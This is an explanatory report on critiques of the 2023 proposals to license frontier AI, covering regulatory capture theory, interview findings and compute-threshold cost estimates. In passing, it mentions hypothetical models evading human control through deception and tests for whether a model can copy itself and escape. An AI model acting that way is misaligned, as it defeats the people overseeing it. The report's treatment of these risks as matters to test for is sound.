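# Regulatory capture and distraction: the critiques of the 2023 proposals to regulate frontier AI

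## What was proposed in 2023, and what did critics object to?

The 2023 proposals to regulate frontier AI called for special rules on the most capable AI models, which a handful of companies were then building. Between May and November, OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft made a similar request. In the same period, 24 authors set out a fuller design in a white paper, and the American and British governments took first steps of their own. Critics objected that such rules would protect the leading companies from competitors, that company staff had helped write proposals presented as independent, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI systems were already causing. The argument has continued through the bills and laws of 2024 to 2026.

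### The terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, usually enormous quantities of text, that people can adapt to many different tasks, unlike a system that only recommends videos. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best-known example. The same model could draft a contract, write software or answer questions about chemistry.

"Frontier model" is a newer and vaguer term. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it in their white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, for a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. Because a model only has to be potentially dangerous to meet this definition, it may fall under the rules before anyone has shown that it is. They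 thought that no model then in use appeared to be that dangerous. They left out narrow systems, even potentially lethal ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws suited those better.

A regulator cannot easily apply that definition to a model nobody has built yet, which makes a compute threshold attractive. Under such a threshold, a rule covers any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The white paper's figure was 10^26 FLOP, probably more than any developer had used on a model by mid-2023. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach it.

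Finally, licensing means that a developer must have government permission before training or releasing a model. This lets the government block a model in advance, whereas it can impose fines only after a company has broken a rule.

### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He began cautiously, suggesting that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). He was blunter later in the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency with the power to grant and withdraw licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). He also proposed safety tests that a model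 must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

He narrowed the request in some of his other answers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where the line would fall, he called a compute threshold the easiest option but said he would prefer a capability threshold, which might cover models able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, researchers and open-source projects would work under a different, lighter framework.

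Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to provide the most powerful models. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in this, saying that a small number of firms is easier to watch but that consumers need enough of them to have a choice. The subcommittee liked him, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

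Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, followed on 25 May, when its president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency to oversee foundation models. Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. In September, Microsoft endorsed a legislative outline by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) described the plan as a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

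The white paper came out on 6 July, and on 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights the explicit focus on frontier models, which the text of the commitments defined as models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. The commitments about particular models therefore did not cover GPT-4 or any other model already on sale. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that there was no mechanism to enforce the commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*.

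President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to wait for anyone's consent. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Two days later, the British government opened a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on its risks. Civil society groups had written to the prime minister to protest that the agenda neglected harms already under way.

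### What the July paper proposed

The white paper gives the most detail of all these documents, and most of the later argument is about something like its design. Anderljung and colleagues began from three difficulties. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and users go on discovering abilities after release. People found, for example, that language models did better on some problems when told to reason step by step. Second, users find prompts that get round safeguards against misuse. Third, models spread beyond the people who are given access. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. Rules for particular sectors such as policing or infrastructure would not reach a criminal with a copy, so Anderljung and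 colleagues wanted duties that begin with the developer, during training.

They put safety standards first, since in 2023 hardly any existed for models of this kind. AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write them, and governments could later turn them into law. For an initial set, they suggested that developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they can control it, let outside experts examine it, fit the terms of release to the risk, and keep monitoring it after release. If a model posed severe risks that its developer could not confidently reduce, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it.

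Regulators would also need to know what was happening inside the companies. The options ranged from voluntary disclosure to mandatory reporting and audits, with protection for whistleblowers.

Licences appear only under the last heading, compliance, where they are the strictest option. The mildest is for companies to certify themselves against the standards, which the authors thought useful but probably insufficient. Next is a supervisory authority that can demand information, name offenders publicly, impose fines and, in egregious cases, bar a company from the market. The last option is to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The authors added that a licence to develop a model might also be needed, because models can be stolen before release and companies often use them internally first. They cited as precedents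 the American rules on experimental aircraft and on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues were much more guarded about this last step, licensing, than Altman or Smith. They wrote that it is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Licensing the models that existed then could create burdens out of proportion to the risk. They worried that premature rules would become fixed before anyone understood the technology well, and they suggested subsidies to keep compliance costs down for smaller organisations. Anderljung and co-authors Schuett and Trager also wrote a short summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It lists among its open questions whether a licensing regime would be "both warranted and feasible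 right now".

It is unclear how long these hedges were meant to apply. The white paper also called it prudent to assume that the next generation of foundation models could qualify as frontier models. On that reasoning, a licensing requirement that would have been excessive in July 2023 might have become appropriate within a release or two, if evidence of serious danger emerged and milder measures looked too weak. Critics who treated the paper as a demand for immediate licensing misread it, but those who thought its proposals were leading towards licensing had some reason to.

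The paper offered the 10^26 figure as an example of a level above which a model might be presumed potentially dangerous, and below which models could receive a blanket exemption, but it made no definite recommendation. A compute threshold is simple and objective, developers know before training starts whether they will cross it, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can probably pay for compliance as well. But algorithms improve, so the same number of calculations yields a more capable model each year, and dangerous models could in time fall below a fixed threshold. To compensate, the paper raised the possibility of a threshold that would fall by formula. It also noted that a second developer could exploit a loophole by taking a freely available model from just below the threshold and training it further.

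The proposals assumed that frontier models would be expensive. The summary put the expected computing cost of one at upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would probably affect only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and place few or no burdens on anyone else. The white paper conceded that if such models ever came within reach of millions of people, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to build defences against misuse.

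### The three charges

"Regulatory capture" is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. People who make this charge most often mean that a policy protects companies from competitors. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licences there, made that argument in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He argued that a licence shuts out whoever does not hold one, and so is "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment".

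Critics also objected that the white paper's authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so a proposal that passes for independent research may reflect those companies' interests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, had expressed a more general distrust in May, before the paper existed. He told senators that the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us" and that independent scientists should get access to models before release. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the objection to their paper, warned of regulatory capture themselves, and in their summary called suspicion of the industry co-authors "healthy".

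Critics called the warnings of human extinction a distraction, arguing that the attention and legislative time they took up would have been better spent on discrimination, fraud and other present harms. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made this argument mildly at the same hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, she named the risk of "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", and gave election misinformation as her example. IBM builds AI models, so it had an interest in rules that applied to uses of AI instead. But Wheeler, who had no such stake, also put fraud and discrimination ahead of what he called the "hypothetical apocalypse".

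These critics wanted different things. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a June 2023 essay that companies large and small should be free to build AI as fast as they could, and he saw the calls for regulation as an attempt to set up a government-protected cartel. The newsletter Understanding AI argued, more moderately, that Congress should not hurry. Wheeler wanted the rules to cover more companies than Altman did. He accepted the new agency and the safety standards, which he called "two-thirds of the right idea", but wanted them to apply to every AI provider. Montgomery preferred to start from existing regulators and to set rules for particular uses, as the European Union was doing in its AI Act, though she accepted that some models might need a licence.

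Marcus is the hardest critic to classify because he supported licensing and warned against capture in the same session. Tech Policy Press reports that he asked for a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer must show that the benefits outweigh the harms before getting a licence. It also reports that he told Welch regulation could become a kind of greenwashing, with burdens so heavy that "only the big players can do it" while nothing else changes. Dropping the licensing plan in Congress would satisfy Andreessen but not Marcus or Wheeler, who wanted a regulator.

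## What is regulatory capture, and how could one tell that it had happened?

The critics who warned of regulatory capture in 2023 mostly meant rules that shut out smaller rivals. Scholars of regulation now also use the term for rules that are too weak because the industry wanted them weak. What counts as evidence depends on which kind of capture is meant. A company that asks for a licensing agency may be trying to keep rivals out, while one that lobbies against the agency may be trying to weaken the rules.

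### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He wrote that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that one clause in a rule can be worth a fortune to a regulated company, so the company pays for lobbyists, lawyers and technical experts. Each member of the public loses only a small amount and has little reason to notice, let alone organise.

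Stigler's best-known version is entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. One of his examples was American air travel. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it had not approved any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

Ernesto Dal Bó, another economist, reviewed the research in 2006 and gave the term a narrow and a broad meaning. Narrowly, capture means that regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Broadly, it means that special interests affect what the state does "in any of its forms", so it covers legislatures as well as agencies, and weak rules as well as strict ones. The problem with the broad meaning is that, on its face, it counts any successful lobbying as capture, even lobbying that improves a law.

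*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book of essays edited by Carpenter and Moss (2013), tried to clarify what Brookings' review of the book, *What is regulatory capture?*, called "a rather undisciplined political idea". In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter wrote that the old picture of powerful firms inevitably buying regulators to build barriers to entry was getting harder to reconcile with the facts. Health, safety and environmental rules had grown, and agencies that oversee a single industry had become much rarer. They thought corrosive capture, in which firms press for weaker rules, weaker enforcement or no rules, was "probably now considerably more common" than industry efforts to expand regulation.

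That judgement was about regulation in general and came a decade before anyone proposed to license frontier models. It may apply less well to the agency Altman asked for, which would have overseen one industry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did.

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, is a good example of corrosive capture. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. According to *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog essay, a federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and that officials had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency and split its work among three new ones. The essay calls this a textbook case of what Stigler described, but in its account the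 drilling companies gained lax enforcement rather than protection from competitors.

### Influence without bribes

Officials can be captured without gifts or payments. In a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss book, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials favour an industry because they share its assumptions, belong to the same social networks or look up to the people who run it. His example was finance before the 2008 crash, when regulators came to identify with the industry they oversaw. The term describes how an industry gains influence, whatever policy results. An official who admires the leading AI companies might agree to a licence that shuts out their rivals, or might decide that such capable people need no supervision.

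Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how self-interested and sincere people can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave it a respectable public case. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day.

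Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, has also cast "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists.

The comparison is useful because it separates the motives of a rule's supporters from the rule's effects. But it doesn't show that a rule is bad. The Baptists might have been right about drink, and the bootleggers' profits would be no evidence against them. Similarly, if frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon, a licence might be worth having even if OpenAI gained from it. To reject the licence, a critic has to argue that the danger is small, that the licence would not reduce it, or that the loss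 of competition would do more harm than the licence prevents.

### A definition with two parts

The clearest definition in the AI literature is in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), by Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the RAND research institute, and three Harvard co-authors. Under their definition, regulatory capture requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced that outcome through particular mechanisms.

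The definition excludes a bad law that Congress writes without any help from companies, which is a policy failure but not capture. It also excludes hard lobbying by companies when the resulting law serves the public. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is unavoidable and even desirable, because regulators need information that only the companies have.

The fault in a bad outcome can lie in the content of a policy, in its enforcement or in the structure of the institutions responsible for it. Companies can bring about such outcomes directly, by lobbying officials, donating to politicians, hiring former government staff or controlling the information that policymakers see. They can also work indirectly, through academics, think tanks, journalists, standards bodies and the public.

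"Against the public interest" is the difficult part of the definition, because people disagree about what the public interest is and about what to compare an outcome with. The California Consumer Privacy Act shows the second difficulty. In 2018 a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and state legislators rushed the act through to head it off. According to Dickinson, they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the act's requirements. The state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs.

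So the industry got weaker rules than the initiative would have imposed, and the large companies got rules that weighed more heavily on small ones. Yet Dickinson, who is generally hostile to new technology laws, grants that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights. The act looks like capture when compared with the initiative, at least to someone who thinks the initiative was good policy, but like progress that business limited when compared with having no privacy law. Anyone who says that an AI law is the product of capture therefore has to say what law they think the country would otherwise have had, and why it would have been better.

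### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out what was happening in American AI policy. Between January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 online interviews, one of them with a group, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He found interviewees through their jobs at relevant institutions, published lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and personal referrals, and aimed for a mix of backgrounds and ideologies. He did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

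Two of the interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, three with European think tanks and one with a British one. Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what they wanted. He then showed each interviewee a table of possible influence mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

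Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Deference to executives and engineers because of their status came up in seven, and influence over the media also came up in seven. Interviewees in only four described donations and gifts as an important channel at the time.

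The examples of agenda-setting do not all favour the same kind of rule. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also described companies asking for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, which was close to IBM's position at the Senate hearing. Some worried that the companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments of July 2023 would become the default for later laws. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images meant policing, military and surveillance uses were ignored. This resembles the charge of distraction, except that the charge concerns attention to extinction.

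Academic capture mostly meant dependence on industry money and computing power, which few universities can match. The same ethics researcher recalled being at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence and asking how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had. But a former congressional staffer pointed out that companies don't need to pay people to change their views, because they can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". If so, an academic can be sincere and still be prominent because a company chose to fund her.

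Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and a shift of duties from the companies that build models to those that use them. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this concern applied. A think-tank executive said that AI developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers, because they still had to commercialise their products successfully. An economist said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out.

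The former staffer, whose explanation was closer to Stigler's, said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would then spend little more on compliance while their competitors would have to come up to the same standard.

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Their view offers limited reassurance, because in early 2024 the United States had almost no binding rules on such models, so an industry that wanted none had not yet lost anything. Wei and colleagues warn against announcing capture while the debate is still going on. They note that the accusation can be counterproductive, citing research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire trade. They also doubt the sincerity of some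 companies' accusations, and list statements by Andreessen and his investment firm among those that seem self-serving.

The sample for the 17 interviews was not random, and people whom the researchers knew supplied some of the names. The counts show how many interviews raised a mechanism, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The researchers also showed interviewees a table of mechanisms, which may have prompted answers they wouldn't have given unaided. Because nobody from a leading AI developer took part, everything about the companies' motives is second-hand. The study looked only for harmful corporate influence and left out any good that industry involvement might do. The study's acknowledgements list nineteen people for conversations and feedback, including Markus Anderljung, the July 2023 white paper's lead author. This connection is slight, but it is relevant to critics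 who think the field is too close-knit.

Still, the interviews are useful evidence of what worried informed outsiders. Some months after the 2023 proposals, the interviewees, who included congressional staff, academics and advocates, were much more concerned about weak rules than about strict ones that would shut out start-ups. They could all have been wrong, but critics who treat the entry-barrier argument as obvious need to explain why so few of the interviewees raised it.

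The AI Accountability Lab's later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found many more instances of suspected influence by using a looser definition. It describes capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. The paper lists 27 patterns of capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 news articles. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This is a helpful catalogue of tactics, but the 249 cases are not necessarily captured policies, because an article can describe a company using a tactic without showing that any policy changed as a result.

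### Is AI safety regulation unusually easy to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (AI & Society, 2025), Thomas Metcalf observes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules for AI, but argues that few of them have thought hard about who might exploit those rules. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves", and sees enormous potential for it in AI safety. He says he aims to argue for caution, and he describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them.

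Dickinson, citing Metcalf, argues that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack the expertise ask for help, and the people best able to give it work for the dominant companies. Those companies can present their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to follow them. Dickinson goes further than Metcalf and would mostly leave AI to general law, such as the existing rules on fraud and negligence, which courts can adapt case by case.

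All this makes capture plausible, but it doesn't settle which kind to expect. A company that knows more than its regulator can persuade the regulator to adopt a demanding test that only large firms can pass. It can equally persuade the regulator that a demanding test is impossible, or that the tests the company already runs are enough. Metcalf's worry therefore gives as much reason to fear weak rules as exclusionary ones. Dickinson's remedy deals only with part of that worry, because an industry that wanted no special regulation would be happy with general law.

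Dean Ball, a policy researcher, also distrusts a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but he gives less weight to the companies' desire for protection. He agrees that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, sometimes just through regular contact with officials. But he says that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that big technology firms have more often exploited existing rules. He worries more about groups outside the industry, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, which all have reason to fear AI. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to seek protection. They might ask it, for instance, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work.

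People who discuss capture in AI usually overlook the danger Ball describes. A rule of that kind could result from heavy lobbying and harm the public, but it would also harm the AI companies. Wei and colleagues looked only at corporate influence, chiefly from the AI industry, so their study sheds little light on this danger.

### Three predictions

Motives are hard to observe, but companies with different motives should respond differently to a bill that would burden them. Under entry-barrier capture, the leading AI companies should back strict rules that bind newcomers. Under corrosive capture, they should oppose binding rules or try to dilute them. If their concern about dangerous models is sincere, they should accept rules that burden them, including rules that burden them more than their rivals. The table applies this test to three kinds of rule.

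| Rule | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict licence that every developer needs | Support | Oppose or dilute | Support, if it would reduce the danger |
| Strict duties on the leading companies alone | Oppose, or ask to extend them to rivals | Oppose or dilute | Support, if they would reduce the danger |
| A light rule close to what the leaders already do | Support, because rivals must catch up | Support, if it heads off a stricter rule | Support, as a first step |

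The last row shows why so many arguments about the companies' motives are inconclusive. If a law required every developer to publish a safety policy, a company that already publishes one would have almost nothing new to do. It might support the law because a start-up would have to hire someone to write a policy, or because legislators who have passed one AI law may not bother to pass a tougher one. It might also think that publication would help outsiders to catch dangerous mistakes. Any of these motives could lead the company to support the law publicly, so its support is almost no evidence of which ones it has.

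Support for a strict universal licence is more informative, because a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would oppose it. But a company might support such a licence because it fears its competitors or because it fears its own models. The best evidence of the second motive is a leading company's support for a rule that burdens the leaders and spares their rivals. Altman told the Senate that he wanted something like this. But a threshold that only the leaders cross today may catch smaller companies later, as Ball points out.

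A company that sincerely fears AI might still oppose a bill because it is badly drafted. The amendments it asks for are more revealing than its overall position, because they may fix the drafting or merely remove the company's own obligations. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a bill publicly while paying an association that lobbies against it.

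To establish capture, one would have to show that the law moved in the direction the company wanted, that the company's influence was the reason, and that the public was worse off as a result. Knowing the company's motives would not be enough, because a company may back a good law for cynical reasons or sincerely persuade legislators to pass a bad one.

Finally, a company's response to a binding law with a real chance of passing is much better evidence of what it wants than its support for regulation when there is no bill. Altman's call for a licensing agency in May 2023 committed OpenAI to nothing, because Congress was not close to voting on one.

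## Would licences and compute thresholds have protected the leading companies from competitors?

Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman asked for, so nobody can measure how it would have affected competition. The argument that it would have protected OpenAI and a few others is based on how licences work, the record of licensing in other industries and the cost of training a model. The argument is strong if every AI developer needs a licence, but weaker if only those training models with more than 10^26 FLOP need one, because in 2023 almost no small company could have paid to train so large a model. As computing gets cheaper, though, a fixed threshold will cover smaller developers each year.

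### How a licence favours established companies

The argument that licences would protect the leading companies begins with the cost of getting one. A developer might have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, pay outside auditors, protect the weights from theft and employ people to deal with the regulator. Much of this work costs about the same whether the model earns $10 million or $10 billion, so it takes a far larger share of a small company's budget.

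Approval also takes time. Marcus's model for AI licensing was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for a standard application was 10.1 months, though the agency may have achieved part of this reduction by accepting weaker evidence. An established AI company could sell its existing models while it waited, but a start-up with one product would have to pay its staff while it had nothing to sell.

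Regulators would have a good deal of discretion, since there is no agreed test of whether a general-purpose model is safe enough. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that drug companies depend on a steady stream of approvals because they make most of their money from their newest products, and that a good reputation with the agency can make approval more likely and faster. This gives an established company a strong reason to behave well. By the same reasoning, a newcomer with no record at the agency would probably wait longer for approval.

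Finally, the leading companies' own procedures could become the rules, as Dickinson warned. In September 2023 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published a policy that made the release of its models depend on its own safety tests. Guha and colleagues think such a policy could easily turn into a licensing regime.

An honest regulator could give established companies all these advantages without meaning to. Carpenter titled a 2004 article on product approval "Protection without Capture". The advantages alone would not meet Wei and colleagues' two-part definition of capture. The loss of competition would still be a drawback to weigh against whatever safety the licence provides.

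The day after Altman testified, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that a licence requirement looked like a good way to dig a moat and fill it with crocodiles, and that antitrust law could do nothing about it because the government would have created the barrier. He argued that a successful start-up could either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence, and that selling would often look better. The buyer would probably get a good price because the seller's alternative was so unattractive. Gans thought that the FDA had already shaped biotechnology in this way, leaving the big pharmaceutical companies in the stronger position.

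If he is right, the number of start-ups would be a poor measure of whether a licence had harmed competition, because there might be many that all hoped to sell to OpenAI or Google. But companies also give up their independence for other reasons. In 2024, when no American law required a licence, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments.

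Other industries offer some evidence. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 of the 355 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, which estimated the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. They also cite a finding that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. These markets are clearly hard to enter, but it is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from the regulator, because a company would have to spend a great deal on discovering and testing a drug even if it didn't need approval. Research on licensed occupations is also mixed. Some studies found that licensing reduced employment, while others found that the quality of care improved when states began to license health workers such as midwives.

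Wheeler's Brookings essay describes a worse outcome at the Federal Communications Commission than strict rules that keep rivals out. Broadcasters originally received their licences in the expectation that they would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. At the industry's urging, the government gradually weakened or dropped those expectations, but the licences still excluded everybody else, so the public ended up with both entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture. The comparison with AI is limited because the scarcity of radio frequencies forced the commission to turn applicants away, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard.

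### What compliance costs beside a training run

A fixed licensing cost weighs more heavily on small projects than on large ones. If, for illustration, a licence cost $20 million per model regardless of size, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, 20 per cent to a $100 million run and 400 per cent to a $5 million run. Requiring a licence for every model would end the $5 million project and hardly affect the $1 billion one. A compute threshold avoids the heaviest of these burdens by exempting the cheapest project.

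Working out which other projects a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt requires converting computation into dollars. A leading chip of 2023 could do about a thousand trillion operations a second at full speed, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 400 trillion useful operations a second is a more realistic assumption. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour.

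Published figures suggest that this is roughly right. The July white paper estimated that computing on this scale would cost nearly $100 million or more. Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), reported in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that an older chip rented for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud service, and the assumed rent is within that range. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That would cost $50 million at the assumed rates, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the actual cost at "a few $10M's".

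So in 2023 the threshold would have exempted both the $5 million run and the $100 million one. The cheapest model it covered would have cost about $139 million, and compliance would have added 14 per cent. A company that can raise $139 million for a single run can probably raise $159 million. This supports the economist who told Wei that worries about competition don't apply to billion-dollar training runs.

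The percentages could be too high or too low. A developer also pays for salaries and failed experiments, so compliance would be a smaller share of its whole budget than of the cost of its final training run. But the $20 million is a guess and leaves out the cost of waiting. At $2 an hour per chip, a company that kept 10,000 rented chips idle through a ten-month review would pay about $146 million for them, more than it had spent on training. A large company would use the chips for something else, but a start-up with one model might have no other use for them. For a well-funded newcomer, the length of the review could matter much more than the cost of the paperwork.

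### A fixed threshold reaches smaller developers

The price of computing falls as chips improve. In the table below, that price halves twice, while the compliance programme still costs $20 million and the threshold stays at 10^26.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 14% |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 29% |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 58% |

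After the price of compute halves once, the $100 million run crosses the threshold and loses its exemption. After it halves again, the rule covers a developer that can spend only $35 million, and compliance adds more than 50% to that. This would happen without any lobbying or change to the law.

Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute, so these models can fall below a fixed threshold, as the white paper foresaw. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

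A fixed compute threshold set for the largest models of 2020 would have covered hundreds of models five years later. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324, though some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search.

Far fewer models exceeded the higher thresholds. In about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 after training it with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and that model may have fallen below the threshold. Companies often don't publish these numbers, and when Epoch AI checked its method of inferring them from test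 scores, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers have released many large models since mid-2025, so the present totals are certainly higher.

Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030, its middle projection was 235, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 foundation models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth, and their wide ranges show how uncertain such extrapolation is.

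However, more models would not necessarily mean more small developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from about a dozen organisations, most of them very large, but they included Inflection and the French start-up Mistral. If the same dozen companies train most of the 235 models, a fixed threshold will give the regulator a lot of work but do little to keep newcomers out. The harm to competition depends on how many companies cross the threshold and how much money they have, and Epoch AI did not forecast either.

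xAI, the first developer to cross 10^26 operations, was itself a newcomer, founded by Elon Musk in 2023, the year of the proposals. At the assumed prices, Grok-3 would have cost about $640 million to train, so a $20 million compliance programme would have added 3 per cent. A slow or hostile regulator might have harmed xAI more than this expense, just as the company was catching up with OpenAI and Google.

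### Would an FDA for AI work?

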